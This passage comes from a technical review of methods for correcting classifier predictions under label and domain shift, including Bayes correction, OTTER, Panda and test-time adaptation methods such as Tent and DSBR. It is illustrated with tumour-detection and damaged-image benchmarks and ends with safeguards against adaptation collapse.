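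Recent estimators are designed to depend less on good calibration or large samples. Kimura's smoothed version of BBSE helps when some classes have few source labels. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace EM's repeated averaging with a single run through the inputs. Their method, LEIP, first counts the classes among the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction by Bayes' rule using the running count, and adds the new top class to the count. Finally, it applies the resulting class shares to every input and counts the top classes again.

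LEIP only needs the top class to be right after each correction, which is less demanding than full calibration. It consistently beat EM on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, across several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift. But counting top classes is known to be biased when classes overlap. In the earlier example with 10% positives, the ideal model predicted "positive" for only 6.2% of inputs, so LEIP's last pass would return 6.2% even if it began with the correct 10%. Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier, which keeps this bias small. For a weak model with a rare class, calibrated EM is safer.

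### Known class shares and a skewed model

A new scanner or stain changes the inputs within each class, so Bayes' rule no longer gives the right correction. If the team knows the true class shares from another source, such as pathology reports, it can instead adjust the model until its predicted shares match them.

With two classes, this means moving the threshold. If half the patches are tumours, the team sets the threshold at the median tumour score across all patches. In the earlier example, where a scanner added 1.5 to every score, the median was 1.5, and setting the threshold there completely reversed the shift.

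The accuracy with a matched threshold depends on how well the model still ranks the inputs. If Hospital 5's ROC-AUC was close to the 97.0% average over all hospital pairs, accuracy would be about 91%, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. With a ROC-AUC of 75%, it would be only about 68%.

With more than two classes, the team adds a separate constant to each class's logit, raising it for under-predicted classes and lowering it for over-predicted ones until the predicted class shares match the target shares. Contextual and batch calibration, which a later section covers, also use class offsets to correct the predictions of prompted language models.

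#### Matching average probabilities

*Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) chooses the constants so that each class's average predicted probability equals its known share. One of its examples is a bank that has issued a new type of credit card and has seen enough fraud to know the rate, but not enough to train a new fraud detector.

Their guarantee holds for any kind of shift. If the class shares are exact, the adjustment lowers the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class), unless the average predictions already match those shares. Plain Bayes' rule has no such guarantee and sometimes raised the loss in their tests. The guarantee also requires the adjustment designed for the chosen loss. The one for log loss, which multiplies probabilities by class weights, can increase the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities.

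The team tested the method on predictions from 590 models, with artificial changes to the class shares, the labels and the inputs. They also gave it incorrect class shares, with errors of 1 to 8 percentage points in each majority class. With these errors, adjustment sometimes increased the loss, but on average it reduced the Brier score more than Bayes' rule did in all 15 combinations of shift size and share error, and reduced the log loss more in 13 of them.

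A lower loss doesn't always mean better decisions. For the model that gives every patch a 60% probability of being normal when only half are, the adjustment changes every probability to 50% and lowers the log loss from 0.714 to 0.693, but the model still can't distinguish normal patches from the others.

#### Averages or counts

Matching the average probabilities and matching the counts of predicted classes can give different results. The ideal model with 10% positives already has an average probability of 10%, so matching averages leaves it alone. Matching counts lowers its threshold until 10% of predictions are positive:

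| | Predicted positive | Recall, positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages match | 6.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% |
| Counts match | 10.0% | 61.2% | 92.2% |

Matching counts finds many more examples of the rare class but slightly lowers accuracy. It depends only on how the model ranks the inputs, which helps after a domain shift, when the model's probabilities may be badly calibrated.

### OTTER

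Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OTTER*, match the counts for any number of classes by optimal transport, the same kind of pairing that Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) uses to estimate accuracy. OTTER uses it to change the predictions:

1. Collect the model's probabilities for a batch of inputs.
2. Set the cost of giving an input a class to −log p, where p is the model's probability for that class.
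3. Fix the number of inputs for each class from the known shares.
4. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost, and use it as the new predictions.

In the COT example, the model gave four patches probabilities of 95%, 85%, 80% and 60% of being normal. Given a tumour share of 50%, OTTER labels the last two as tumours. EM would label all four as normal, because each is more likely to be normal than a tumour and its estimated tumour share therefore falls to zero.

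#### What the guarantee covers

OTTER doesn't need the source shares, so it is useful for models such as CLIP, whose training data has no known class shares for a new task. Suppose the model's bias adds a constant to the cost of "tumour" for every input. OTTER fixes the number of tumour labels, so the constant adds the same amount to the total cost of every allowed assignment and doesn't change which one has the lowest total. The Bayes correction and the offset from the new scanner are both constants of this kind, so OTTER removes both without estimating either.

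From this, Shin and colleagues prove that OTTER gives the best possible predictions under label shift if the model is calibrated on the source and the class shares are right. The theorem refers to the true class shares, but the proof uses the shares that an ideal classifier would predict. These can differ, as in the example where 10% of cases are positive but the ideal model predicts only 6.2% positives. OTTER would give the second row of the table, with an accuracy of 92.2% instead of the best possible 93.0%. The difference is small in this example, but the guarantee is only approximate when classes overlap.

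#### Results with true and estimated shares

In the main experiments, OTTER used the exact class shares of each test set. It raised CLIP's accuracy on all 17 image datasets, by 4.8 points on average. On four text datasets, it raised the accuracy of the language model BERT by 15.5 points.

The text figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the accuracy on two of the datasets could come from the class shares alone. About 95% of the Amazon reviews belong to one class, so assigning labels at random in the right proportions would be 90.7% accurate. OTTER reached 91.7%. On a set of online comments, random assignment would be 80.7% accurate, and OTTER reached 81.4%. Balanced accuracy would have been a better measure for both. The image results don't have this problem, since most of those datasets have many classes of similar size.

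Shin and colleagues also tested OTTER with shares they estimated with BBSE from ten labelled examples per class. The last column gives the total variation distance between the estimated and true shares.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | OTTER, true shares | OTTER, estimated shares | Error in the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 60.2% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 17.5% |
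| Cats and dogs, 37 breeds | 83.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 21.9% |
| Satellite images | 32.9% | 42.0% | 34.0% | 40.4% |
| SUN397, 397 types of scene | 47.1% | 54.1% | 25.6% | 50.3% |

With estimated shares, accuracy fell on 13 of the 17 image datasets, and the average gain of 4.8 points became an average loss of 4.0. Accuracy still rose on all four text datasets, probably because they have only two or three classes.

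The earlier bound on the error rate explains part of this loss. OTTER forces the predicted shares to equal the shares it receives, so its error rate can't be lower than the error in those shares. On SUN397, no model could have exceeded 49.7% accuracy on average. In a separate test, Shin and colleagues distorted the true shares by up to 20% and found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the distortion.

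#### Batches and single inputs

OTTER assigns labels to a whole batch, so one patient's result can depend on who else is in the batch. Small batches also rarely have exactly the expected class shares. If a clinic processes 20 patches at a time and half of all its patches are tumours, the tumour share of a batch differs from 50% by about 9 points on average. Forcing an even split would cause an average error rate of at least about 9%, even for a model that ranks every patch perfectly.

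A variant, R-OTTER, avoids both problems by learning one weight per class from OTTER's labels on an unlabelled batch, then applying these fixed weights to each new input. Its results were weaker, however. It improved accuracy on nine of the 17 image datasets and reduced it on eight, for an average gain of 1.4 points.

A competing method, Prior Matching, tunes class weights until the average predicted probabilities match the prior. Its accuracy on SUN397 was only 6.7%, probably because the weights were poorly tuned. Shin and colleagues say that it works as well as OTTER when properly optimised, and Heiser and colleagues show how to find the weights reliably by convex optimisation.

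Sometimes a team can set the true class shares by design. In multiple-choice tests, for example, language models often favour one answer letter. Shuffling the options makes each letter correct equally often, so OTTER can assume an even split. Doing this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 36.0% to 45.5% on a set of science questions.

### Subtracting a shared component

If the class shares are unknown but the same kind of damage affects every image, a team can try to estimate what the damage adds to the features. Deng and colleagues do this for CLIP with Panda, a method from November 2025. The idea is to make images that contain the damage but no recognisable object:

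1. Cut each image in a batch of 100 into 49 square patches.
2. Shuffle the patches of all the images together and assemble ten new images from them.
3. Compute CLIP's feature vectors for the ten shuffled images and average them.
4. Subtract a multiple β of this average from the feature vector of each original image.
5. Classify the results as usual.

Shuffling preserves noise and blur but destroys the shape of a horse or a ship. Panda uses the same ten extra images for the whole batch, so it added less than 10% to the running time of every method tested.

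The table gives accuracy averaged over 15 types of damage at the highest severity. Tent is a test-time adaptation method that updates some of the model's weights to make its predictions more confident.

| Test images | CLIP | CLIP with Panda | Tent | Tent with Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.0% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.8% | 33.4% | 35.7% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.5% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 28.2% |

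Panda has a modest effect on CLIP alone and can reduce accuracy when images are only mildly corrupted. On ImageNet-C images with altered brightness, it lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 53.3%. The gain with Tent is much larger because Tent learns from its own predictions and can amplify an initial skew in them. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, Tent's predictions became more skewed as it processed more images, and it eventually collapsed. Adding Panda kept it stable.

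The published gains are probably a little too high. For each combination of method and dataset, Deng and colleagues tried ten values of β and reported the best result, which a team couldn't identify without labels. But accuracy improved over a wide range of values, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

#### Why it reduces the skew

Deng and colleagues support Panda with a theorem about the one-dimensional case described earlier, in which the damage adds noise with a mean of zero. The theorem shows that subtracting a quantity that correlates with this noise can improve accuracy. For example, with noise as strong as the class signal and a correlation of 0.8, accuracy can rise from 75% to 83%. Because this noise causes no skew, the theorem explains only the loss and partial recovery of accuracy, not the reduced skew.

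A simpler argument fits the method better. After the subtraction, an image with feature vector v gets this score for a class with vector t:

(v − βn̄)·t = v·t − βn̄·t

where n̄ is the average vector of the shuffled images. The last term is the same for every image in the batch. Panda without adaptation is therefore a set of class offsets that the team estimates from the images, with no need to know the class shares. It can correct a skew that all the images share, but it can't undo damage that varies from image to image. The measurements agree with this: Panda narrowed the gap between true shares and average probabilities for all 15 types of damage on CIFAR-10-C. Averaging predictions over many slightly altered copies of each image, a common alternative, widened the gap for 11 of them.

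By the same argument, Panda could fail when most images in a batch belong to one class, because the shuffled images may still carry that class's colours and textures, and subtracting them would penalise the correct answer. Tissue images could be difficult even in balanced batches, because a small piece of tumour probably still looks like tumour. Deng and colleagues tested Panda only on everyday photographs.

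### How a correction can do harm

The most dangerous mistake is to apply Bayes' rule with estimated class shares when the skew in predictions comes from the model's errors. At Hospital 5, half the patches were tumours, and the illustrative tissue model missed most of them. BBSE assumes label shift, so it would estimate a tumour share of 11.1%. With equal source classes, the correction multiplies the tumour odds by 0.111/0.889, or 0.125. A patch with an 80% tumour probability drops to 33%, and only patches above 88.9% keep their tumour label, so the model misses even more tumours.

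The two-class scoring example shows how large the errors can be. In the first two rows of the table, the model predicts "positive" for 23.4% of inputs and BBSE estimates a true share of 11.0%. In the third row, the estimate is just above 100%, which the team would cap at 100%. The last column matches the predictions to a share of 50%.

| What changed | Uncorrected accuracy | Bayes' rule with the estimated share | Offset matched to 50% |
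|---|---|---|---|
| The share of positives fell from 50% to 11.0% | 84.1% | 92.5% | 60.3% |
| The positives' mean score drifted from +1 to −0.5 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| A scanner added 1.5 to every score | 65.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Bayes' rule lowers the recall of positives from 30.9% to 6.1% in the second row and makes the classifier label every input positive in the third. But an offset matched to an outdated share does even more harm in the first row, where the loss is 24 points. Switching to EM would not remove the danger, because it relies on the same assumption as BBSE.

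Labelling a small sample can catch these mistakes before the correction is deployed. The team should draw the sample at random from the inputs whose predicted class would change, because the correction affects accuracy only through them. If it would change some "tumour" predictions to "normal", it improves accuracy only when fewer than half of these patches are tumours. By Bayes' rule, the share that are tumours is 24% in the first row and 64% in the second. Fifty labels would usually be enough to distinguish the two. If missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, the team should apply the correction only when the share is well below half.

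### Choosing a correction

| What the team knows about the target | Correction | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| The class shares, and that inputs within each class look the same | Bayes' rule | That the source shares describe the actual training data |
| Only that inputs within each class look the same | EM, after calibration with class constants | That EM recovers known shares on resampled validation data |
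| The class shares, but inputs look different | A matched threshold, class offsets or OTTER | That the ROC-AUC on a labelled sample is still high and the shares are accurate |
| Only that all images have the same kind of damage | Panda, for CLIP-like models | That shuffled patches no longer reveal the class |
| The class shares, and that the model ranks inputs poorly | None of these; adapt or retrain the model | Whether any labelled target data is available for training |
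| None of the above | None yet | A random labelled sample, to find out which row applies |

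## Adapting the model on unlabelled data

If a shift has damaged how a model ranks its inputs, adjusting the outputs can't fully repair the ranking, so a team may have to change the model itself. Test-time adaptation does this on unlabelled target data as it arrives. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that update normalisation layers, prompts, small add-on modules or the full set of weights. Because the data has no labels, most methods train on the model's own predictions, so a skew in the predictions also skews the training.

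### Entropy minimisation

Tent, a method from 2021, trains a model to be more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

With two classes, a prediction has an entropy of 0.67 at 60% confidence, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. For each batch, Tent averages the entropies and takes one gradient step to lower the average. It changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, so the features move while the final classifier's boundaries stay fixed.

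The reasoning behind Tent is that confident predictions are more often right. But entropy doesn't depend on which class the model is confident about. A model that labels every patch "normal" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

### How a skew grows

A simplified calculation shows how Tent can enlarge a skew. Suppose a two-class tissue model predicts "normal" for 85% of patches and "tumour" for the rest, all with 90% confidence. All patches share the same network parameters, and the simplest change that affects them all is adding a constant to every patch's log-odds of being normal. Raising the constant makes the "normal" predictions more confident, while lowering it makes the "tumour" predictions more confident. Each patch has an equally strong influence on the constant at first, but "normal" predictions outnumber "tumour" predictions 85 to 15, so Tent raises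 it. The "tumour" predictions become less confident and eventually switch to "normal", after which they also push the constant up.

A smaller skew may stop growing. As the constant rises, the "normal" predictions become so confident that they pull less, while the "tumour" predictions become less confident and at first pull harder. At 90% confidence, the two sides balance before any patch changes class if less than about 65% of the predictions are "normal". At 95% confidence, the limit is about 85%, so the same skew is more dangerous in a less confident model. A real update changes thousands of parameters at once, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict when a given network will collapse.

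Nielen and colleagues explain the process using the clusters described earlier. Nearby inputs get similar gradients, so entropy minimisation tightens whatever group they are in. If a shift has pushed tumour patches into the normal cluster, the update tightens this mixed cluster and draws more uncertain patches into it, so the next update starts from a larger skew.

The table shows the predicted shares before and after adaptation for the networks from the first section.

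| Target data | Class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At Hospital 5, the adapted network missed every tumour. Accuracy in fog after adaptation was at most 0.9%. But entropy minimisation doesn't always amplify a skew. At Hospital 4, it reduced the distance between predicted and true class shares from 13.0 percentage points to 2.6.

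Nielen and colleagues call the initial skew the root cause of collapse. These cases fit that claim but can't establish it, because a severe shift tends to produce both a larger skew and worse features. Their corrective, described below, is better evidence. It changes only how much each predicted class counts in training, and it prevents the collapses.

In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) prove a related result for models like CLIP. If a model ranks the same class first for every input in a batch, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy. Lowering L to 0.1 therefore forces the average above 90%. But the theorem assumes that every prediction in the batch is already the same. It shows that entropy minimisation makes those predictions more confident, not how a moderate skew towards one class becomes a complete one.

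### Dropping unreliable inputs

One remedy is to leave doubtful predictions out of the update. EATA and SAR, two successors to Tent, skip inputs whose predictions have entropy above a fixed threshold. As a second check, DeYO cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and predicts again. If the probability of the originally predicted class barely drops, the prediction probably didn't depend on the object's shape, so DeYO leaves the image out.

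Filtering discards a lot of data and still lets many errors through. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that DeYO adapted on only about 14% of test images, and that the model's predictions were correct for only 60–70% of those images. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeYO used 28% of the images, and just over half of the predictions on them were correct. Their method, DualTTA, lowers entropy on predictions that are probably right and raises it on those that are probably wrong. To tell them apart, it checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image's style is altered but changes when its content is shuffled.

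SAR also looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so that one noisy update does less harm. Its designers had noticed that gradients grew sharply just before a collapse and attributed the collapse to a few inputs with very large gradients. Nielen and colleagues tested this by sorting inputs into groups by gradient size before adaptation, then adapting on each group separately. The groups performed about the same as one another, both where adaptation worked and where it failed. They conclude that large gradients are an effect of collapse, but they measured only initial gradients, so the test can't rule out harm from inputs whose gradients become large later.

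They think entropy filters instead work by removing many of the wrongly assigned inputs near the boundary, which helps the clusters separate.

Adaptation can also lower accuracy when some inputs belong to unknown classes. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, tested a vision transformer (ViT) on damaged ImageNet photographs. With only known classes in the stream, EATA raised accuracy from 49.8% to 59.5%. When half the images showed objects outside the 1,000 classes, its accuracy on the known classes averaged 45.5%, worse than with no adaptation. In the worst of six such mixtures, which used images of textures, it was 17.7%.

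### Rewarding varied predictions

Another approach adds a term that rewards variety across the batch. The usual choice is the mutual information between inputs and predictions:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

For a two-class model that is certain of every prediction, the second term is zero. The value of I is then 0 if all predictions are "normal", 0.42 if they split 85 to 15, and 0.69 if they split evenly. Entropy minimisation alone can't distinguish these cases. Kang and Guo point out that if a shift makes all the predictions nearly identical, I is close to zero whichever class they favour, so it no longer helps prevent collapse when the danger is greatest.

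ROID instead gives more weight to inputs whose predicted probabilities differ from the model's recent average prediction, so inputs from over-predicted classes have less influence. It also averages the model's adapted weights with the original ones to limit drift, and adjusts predictions using class shares estimated from the current batch.

### DSBR

Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), the method that Nielen and colleagues propose, gives every predicted class the same total influence. It keeps a running frequency P_k for each class k and divides each input's entropy by the frequency of its predicted class:

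loss = (1/B) Σ H(x) / (K · P_ŷ(x))

where B is the batch size, K is the number of classes and ŷ(x) is the predicted class of input x. After each batch, the running frequency becomes

new P_k = α · old P_k + (1 − α) · (share of the batch predicted as k)

It starts at 1/K, and the decay α is normally 0.9.

If 85 of the 100 patches in a batch are predicted normal, weights computed from the batch's own frequencies would be 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 for each "normal" prediction and 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33 for each "tumour" prediction, giving each group a total weight of 50. In the earlier calculation with a shared constant, the two groups' pulls on the constant would then cancel, and it would not change.

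The running frequency introduces the correction gradually. If every batch split 85 to 15, the weights would be:

| Batches seen | Running share of "normal" | Weight of a "normal" prediction | Weight of a "tumour" prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 80.7% | 0.62 | 2.60 |
| Many | 85.0% | 0.59 | 3.33 |

Without the running average, DSBR would have no effect on a stream of single images. Each batch would contain one predicted class with a frequency of 100%, so every input would get the same weight, as in Tent.

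DELTA (2023) already reweighted the loss by predicted class to counter class bias. In segmentation, *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) averages the loss separately over pixels predicted as foreground and background, then gives the two averages equal weight. It proves that, in a simple model, the loss then doesn't favour shifting all the predictions towards the larger class. The proof assumes that the predicted labels used for training are correct, which is far from true at Hospital 5.

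#### Results on medical images

Nielen and colleagues adapted the model on 80% of each medical target dataset and measured balanced accuracy on the other 20%. The table shows averages over all pairs of source and target. DeYO has no result for brain scans because its shuffling doesn't work on three-dimensional images.

| Network and method | Tumours in four organs | Mammograms | Tissue from five hospitals | Brain scans |
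|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, unadapted | 86.6% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 42.9% |
| Tent | 88.5% | 58.8% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
| SAR | 86.6% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 44.2% |
| ROID | 87.2% | 56.6% | 94.8% | 44.4% |
| DeYO | 76.1% | 60.9% | 92.7% | – |
| DSBR | 89.9% | 62.7% | 96.5% | 44.0% |
| ViT, unadapted | 87.1% | 54.4% | 87.0% | 37.2% |
| ROID | 88.0% | 54.5% | 94.3% | 38.2% |
| DSBR | 88.8% | 55.2% | 95.6% | 36.5% |

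DSBR's average gain was 4.2 points for the ResNet and 2.6 for the ViT, compared with 1.7 and 2.3 for ROID. Most of DSBR's gain came from the five hospitals. Without them, its average gain would be 2.6 points for the ResNet and 0.6 for the ViT. Its overall 0.3-point lead over ROID on the ViT is well within the variation between runs.

Tent gained half a point on average across the hospitals with the ResNet, but it collapsed to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, so it must have helped on others. DSBR didn't collapse on any pair. SAR was safe mainly because it hardly changed the models.

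The hospital data suit DSBR because their classes are evenly split. A team that knows this could instead set the threshold at the median score, which takes much less computation and can't collapse. Nielen and colleagues compared DSBR only with other adaptation methods, not with this threshold. DSBR may do more than move a threshold, since it raised the ResNet's ROC-AUC across the hospitals from 97.0% to 98.8%, while Tent lowered it to 93.9%. Across all four datasets, however, DSBR improved ROC-AUC by only 0.2 points. Nielen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the entropy objective, which also makes wrong predictions more confident.

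#### Results on damaged photographs

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, first with one type of damage at a time and then with all 15 types mixed together.

| Method | ResNet, one type | ResNet, mixed | ViT, one type | ViT, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 32.1% | 51.9% | 33.1% |
| SAR | 36.7% | 38.5% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
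| ROID | 46.8% | 37.6% | 64.6% | 57.2% |
| DeYO | 44.1% | 39.4% | 61.8% | 53.6% |
| DSBR, decay 0.9 | 48.8% | 41.4% | 64.4% | 59.5% |
| DSBR, decay 0.99 | 49.7% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 60.9% |

DSBR performs best in all four columns, though its lead over ROID is negligible on the ViT with one type of damage. In fog, Tent's predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches. DSBR started from the same skew but had spread its predictions across the classes by about batch 400.

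### When the classes arrive unevenly

All these corrections except filtering favour varied predictions, which can be wrong if some classes really are more common in the inputs. Nielen and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting the images so that one class dominated each batch. They also tested batches of one image.

| Method | ResNet, sorted | ResNet, single images | ViT, sorted | ViT, single images |
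|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 30.3% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| SAR | 37.8% | 35.8% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| ROID | 2.7% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.1% |
| DeYO | 44.1% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| DSBR, decay 0.9 | 38.2% | 38.3% | 42.2% | 55.9% |
| DSBR, decay 0.99 | 46.8% | 41.6% | 56.2% | 58.2% |

On the ViT, sorting reduced the accuracy of DSBR with decay 0.9 from 64.4% to 42.2%, which removed nearly all the benefit of adapting. This happened because DSBR gave wrong predictions more weight than correct ones. Suppose the first batch contains 64 images of one class, and the model labels 26 correctly and gives each of the others a different wrong label. The correct class then looks over-predicted, so each correctly labelled image gets a weight of 0.024 and each mislabelled one gets 0.41, about 17 times as much. With decay 0.99, the weights are 0.20 and 0.87,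 a ratio of about 4, because the running frequency changes more slowly.

More surprisingly, ROID reached 86.4% on the ViT, above the 84.5% that Yang and colleagues measured for a ViT of the same size on undamaged photographs. ROID probably benefits from the sorting. If nearly every image in a batch has the same class, the batch's average prediction reveals that class, and ROID's adjustment then assigns uncertain images to it. This only works if the average points to the right class, which may be why ROID fell to 2.7% on the less accurate ResNet. With single images, it did no better than guessing on either network. A team whose inputs don't arrive sorted by class is unlikely to reach 86.4%.

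In a sorted stream, every class still appears equally often over the whole stream. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tested streams in which the class totals are uneven. In each segment of damaged photographs, 50 classes have 100 images each and the other 950 have one each, so the 50 make up 84% of the images.

Their method, SCALAR, keeps the model's last 1,024 predictions. It multiplies each class's probabilities by a factor so that the class averages match a chosen target, rescales each input's probabilities to sum to one, and repeats this five times. The model then trains partly on the adjusted probabilities. They added SCALAR to a method that trains a network to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself. The table gives error rates on the uneven stream.

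| Speed of adaptation | Without SCALAR | Target: equal shares | Target: true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

At high speed, the original method collapsed in two of three runs, while SCALAR never collapsed, even with a badly wrong target. At low speed, neither method collapsed, and the wrong target lowered performance by 1.6 points. An even target is therefore worth the possible loss in performance when adaptation is unstable.

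An even target is a greater disadvantage when some classes never appear. In a stream with only 50 of the 1,000 classes, slow adaptation with EATA reduced the error from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes through the data. SCALAR reduced it only to 48.7% with an even target, but to 42.6% with the true class shares.

The high speed in the table used the same learning rate as the paper's ordinary ImageNet-C experiments, so the collapse seen there could happen in practice. In a separate test, Tent collapsed in every run at medium and high speed, but those learning rates were 320 and 600 times the best one. EATA collapsed in four of eight runs at 60 times its stable rate.

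Unlike SCALAR, DSBR equalises the influence of the predicted classes without forcing their shares to be equal. In the calculation with a shared constant, suppose 85% of the patches really are normal and every prediction is correct. Plain entropy minimisation would push the constant up and could make a correct histogram wrong, while DSBR's weights would leave the constant unchanged. It is still unknown whether this holds for real networks with uneven classes, because the sorted streams don't test that case.

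#### Controls without a domain shift

A method that corrects for shifts in images should have little effect on ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues tested this for several methods on streams of 5,000 undamaged photographs each. One was their own method, TALOR, which corrects the features just before the final classifier and leaves the weights unchanged. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points. In the uneven streams, class frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution, with the most common class 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

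| Method | Evenly split | Uneven, 10 to 1 | Uneven, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALOR | +0.12 | −0.16 | −0.46 |
| EATA | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| SAR | +0.08 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| COME, a cautious form of entropy minimisation | −0.32 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

None of the methods did serious harm, even under a strong label shift. But each stream was only about 80 batches long, the model was already accurate, and the controls didn't include Tent, ROID or DSBR. The controls are therefore not evidence that balancing the predicted classes is safe when class frequencies have really changed.

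### Estimating class shares during adaptation

The true class shares were the better target in most of SCALAR's tests, so several recent methods try to estimate them from the stream. This is difficult because the model's predictions reflect both the true shares and the model's errors. Kang and Guo found that using the average prediction as the target lowers accuracy sharply, because that average contains the whole skew.

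CAMA instead uses class ranks to set a reference for the model's average prediction. Before any update, it goes through the first few batches and scores each class as one divided by its rank, so an input's top class gets 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. It rescales each input's scores to add up to one, averages them over the inputs and moves the result a little closer to an even split. During adaptation, it rewards confident and varied predictions while keeping the average prediction near this reference. In tests on seven CLIP-like models and three sets of damaged images, CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations.

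Using ranks weakens real and mistaken skews equally. With two classes, the top class gets two-thirds of each input's score, so an 85 to 15 split becomes 62 to 38 whether the tissue is healthy or the model is missing tumours. At the hypothetical hospital where 85.7% of patches are normal, CAMA's reference would be far too even.

*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trained a model on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and compared two corrections, dividing by the training class shares and assuming equal shares. The better choice depended on whether the class shares had changed. When the target classes became roughly equal, dividing by the training shares gave higher accuracy because it removed the model's tendency to favour common classes. When the target was as unbalanced as the training data, that tendency was justified and dividing by the training shares suppressed it, so assuming equal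 shares did better.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) presents a method that updates the estimated class shares continuously, using an online version of the EM algorithm. The method represents the unknown shares by a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions. But it assumes label shift, so a new stain would distort its estimates, as it would those of BBSE.

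### Adapting before deployment

A team with the source data and a large unlabelled target sample can adapt the model offline. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of this under changing class proportions in *RLSbench*. They took 14 image, text and tabular datasets, each with real or artificial domain shifts, and resampled the target classes to different proportions. They compared 13 methods on the resulting 560 source-target pairs, training more than 30,000 models.

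The methods often improved on a model trained only on source data while the class shares stayed about the same. When the shares changed severely, almost all of them fell below it. Two additions largely fixed this:

1. Sample the source data so that every class is equally common.
2. At the start of each training round, predict labels for the target data and sample equal numbers from each predicted class.
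3. Run one round of the chosen adaptation method on both samples, then return to step 2.
4. After the last round, estimate the target's class shares with a label-shift method such as EM.
5. Multiply the model's probabilities by the estimated shares and rescale them to add up to one.

Step 2 balances the classes by sampling, whereas DSBR uses weighting. Step 5 then restores the uneven class shares that the balanced training ignored, and DSBR has no equivalent step. Together, the additions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class shares changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same.

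The order of the steps matters because label-shift estimates become inaccurate when the inputs within each class have changed. Adapting the model first should reduce that change, and Garg and colleagues did get better estimates from adapted models than from unadapted ones on images. Adaptation didn't improve the estimates on text, where the best approach overall was to apply only step 5 to the unadapted model. For Tent and two other methods, step 5 slightly reduced accuracy when the class shares had barely changed.

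Stopping training when accuracy peaked on source data, rather than on labelled target data, lowered accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Using even a small labelled target sample to decide when to stop could recover some of that loss.

### A safe procedure

Adaptation can make a working model useless without any visible error, so a team needs safeguards before the first update.

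It is best to check the histogram of predicted classes before adapting the model, because entropy minimisation is most dangerous when the predictions are strongly skewed and confidence is low. If the ROC-AUC on a labelled sample is still high, a new threshold or class offset is safer than entropy minimisation. If the class frequencies have really changed, the skew may not need repair.

**The team should hold out some target data.** Nielen and colleagues set aside a fifth because accuracy averaged over the adaptation run can hide a late collapse. A model that is 90% accurate on its first 9,000 inputs and 50% accurate on the next 1,000 still averages 86%. The team should choose whole slides or patients at random for the held-out set, and label a few hundred of its inputs if it can.

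The team can track the predicted class shares by running the current model on the same held-out inputs every few batches. Because the inputs are fixed, any change in the shares must come from the model. Amar and Lindenbaum summarise the spread as an effective number of classes, the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. Computed from the predicted shares at Hospital 5, this number is 1.5 before adaptation and 1 after the collapse. In fog it falls from at most 300 to about 1.1.

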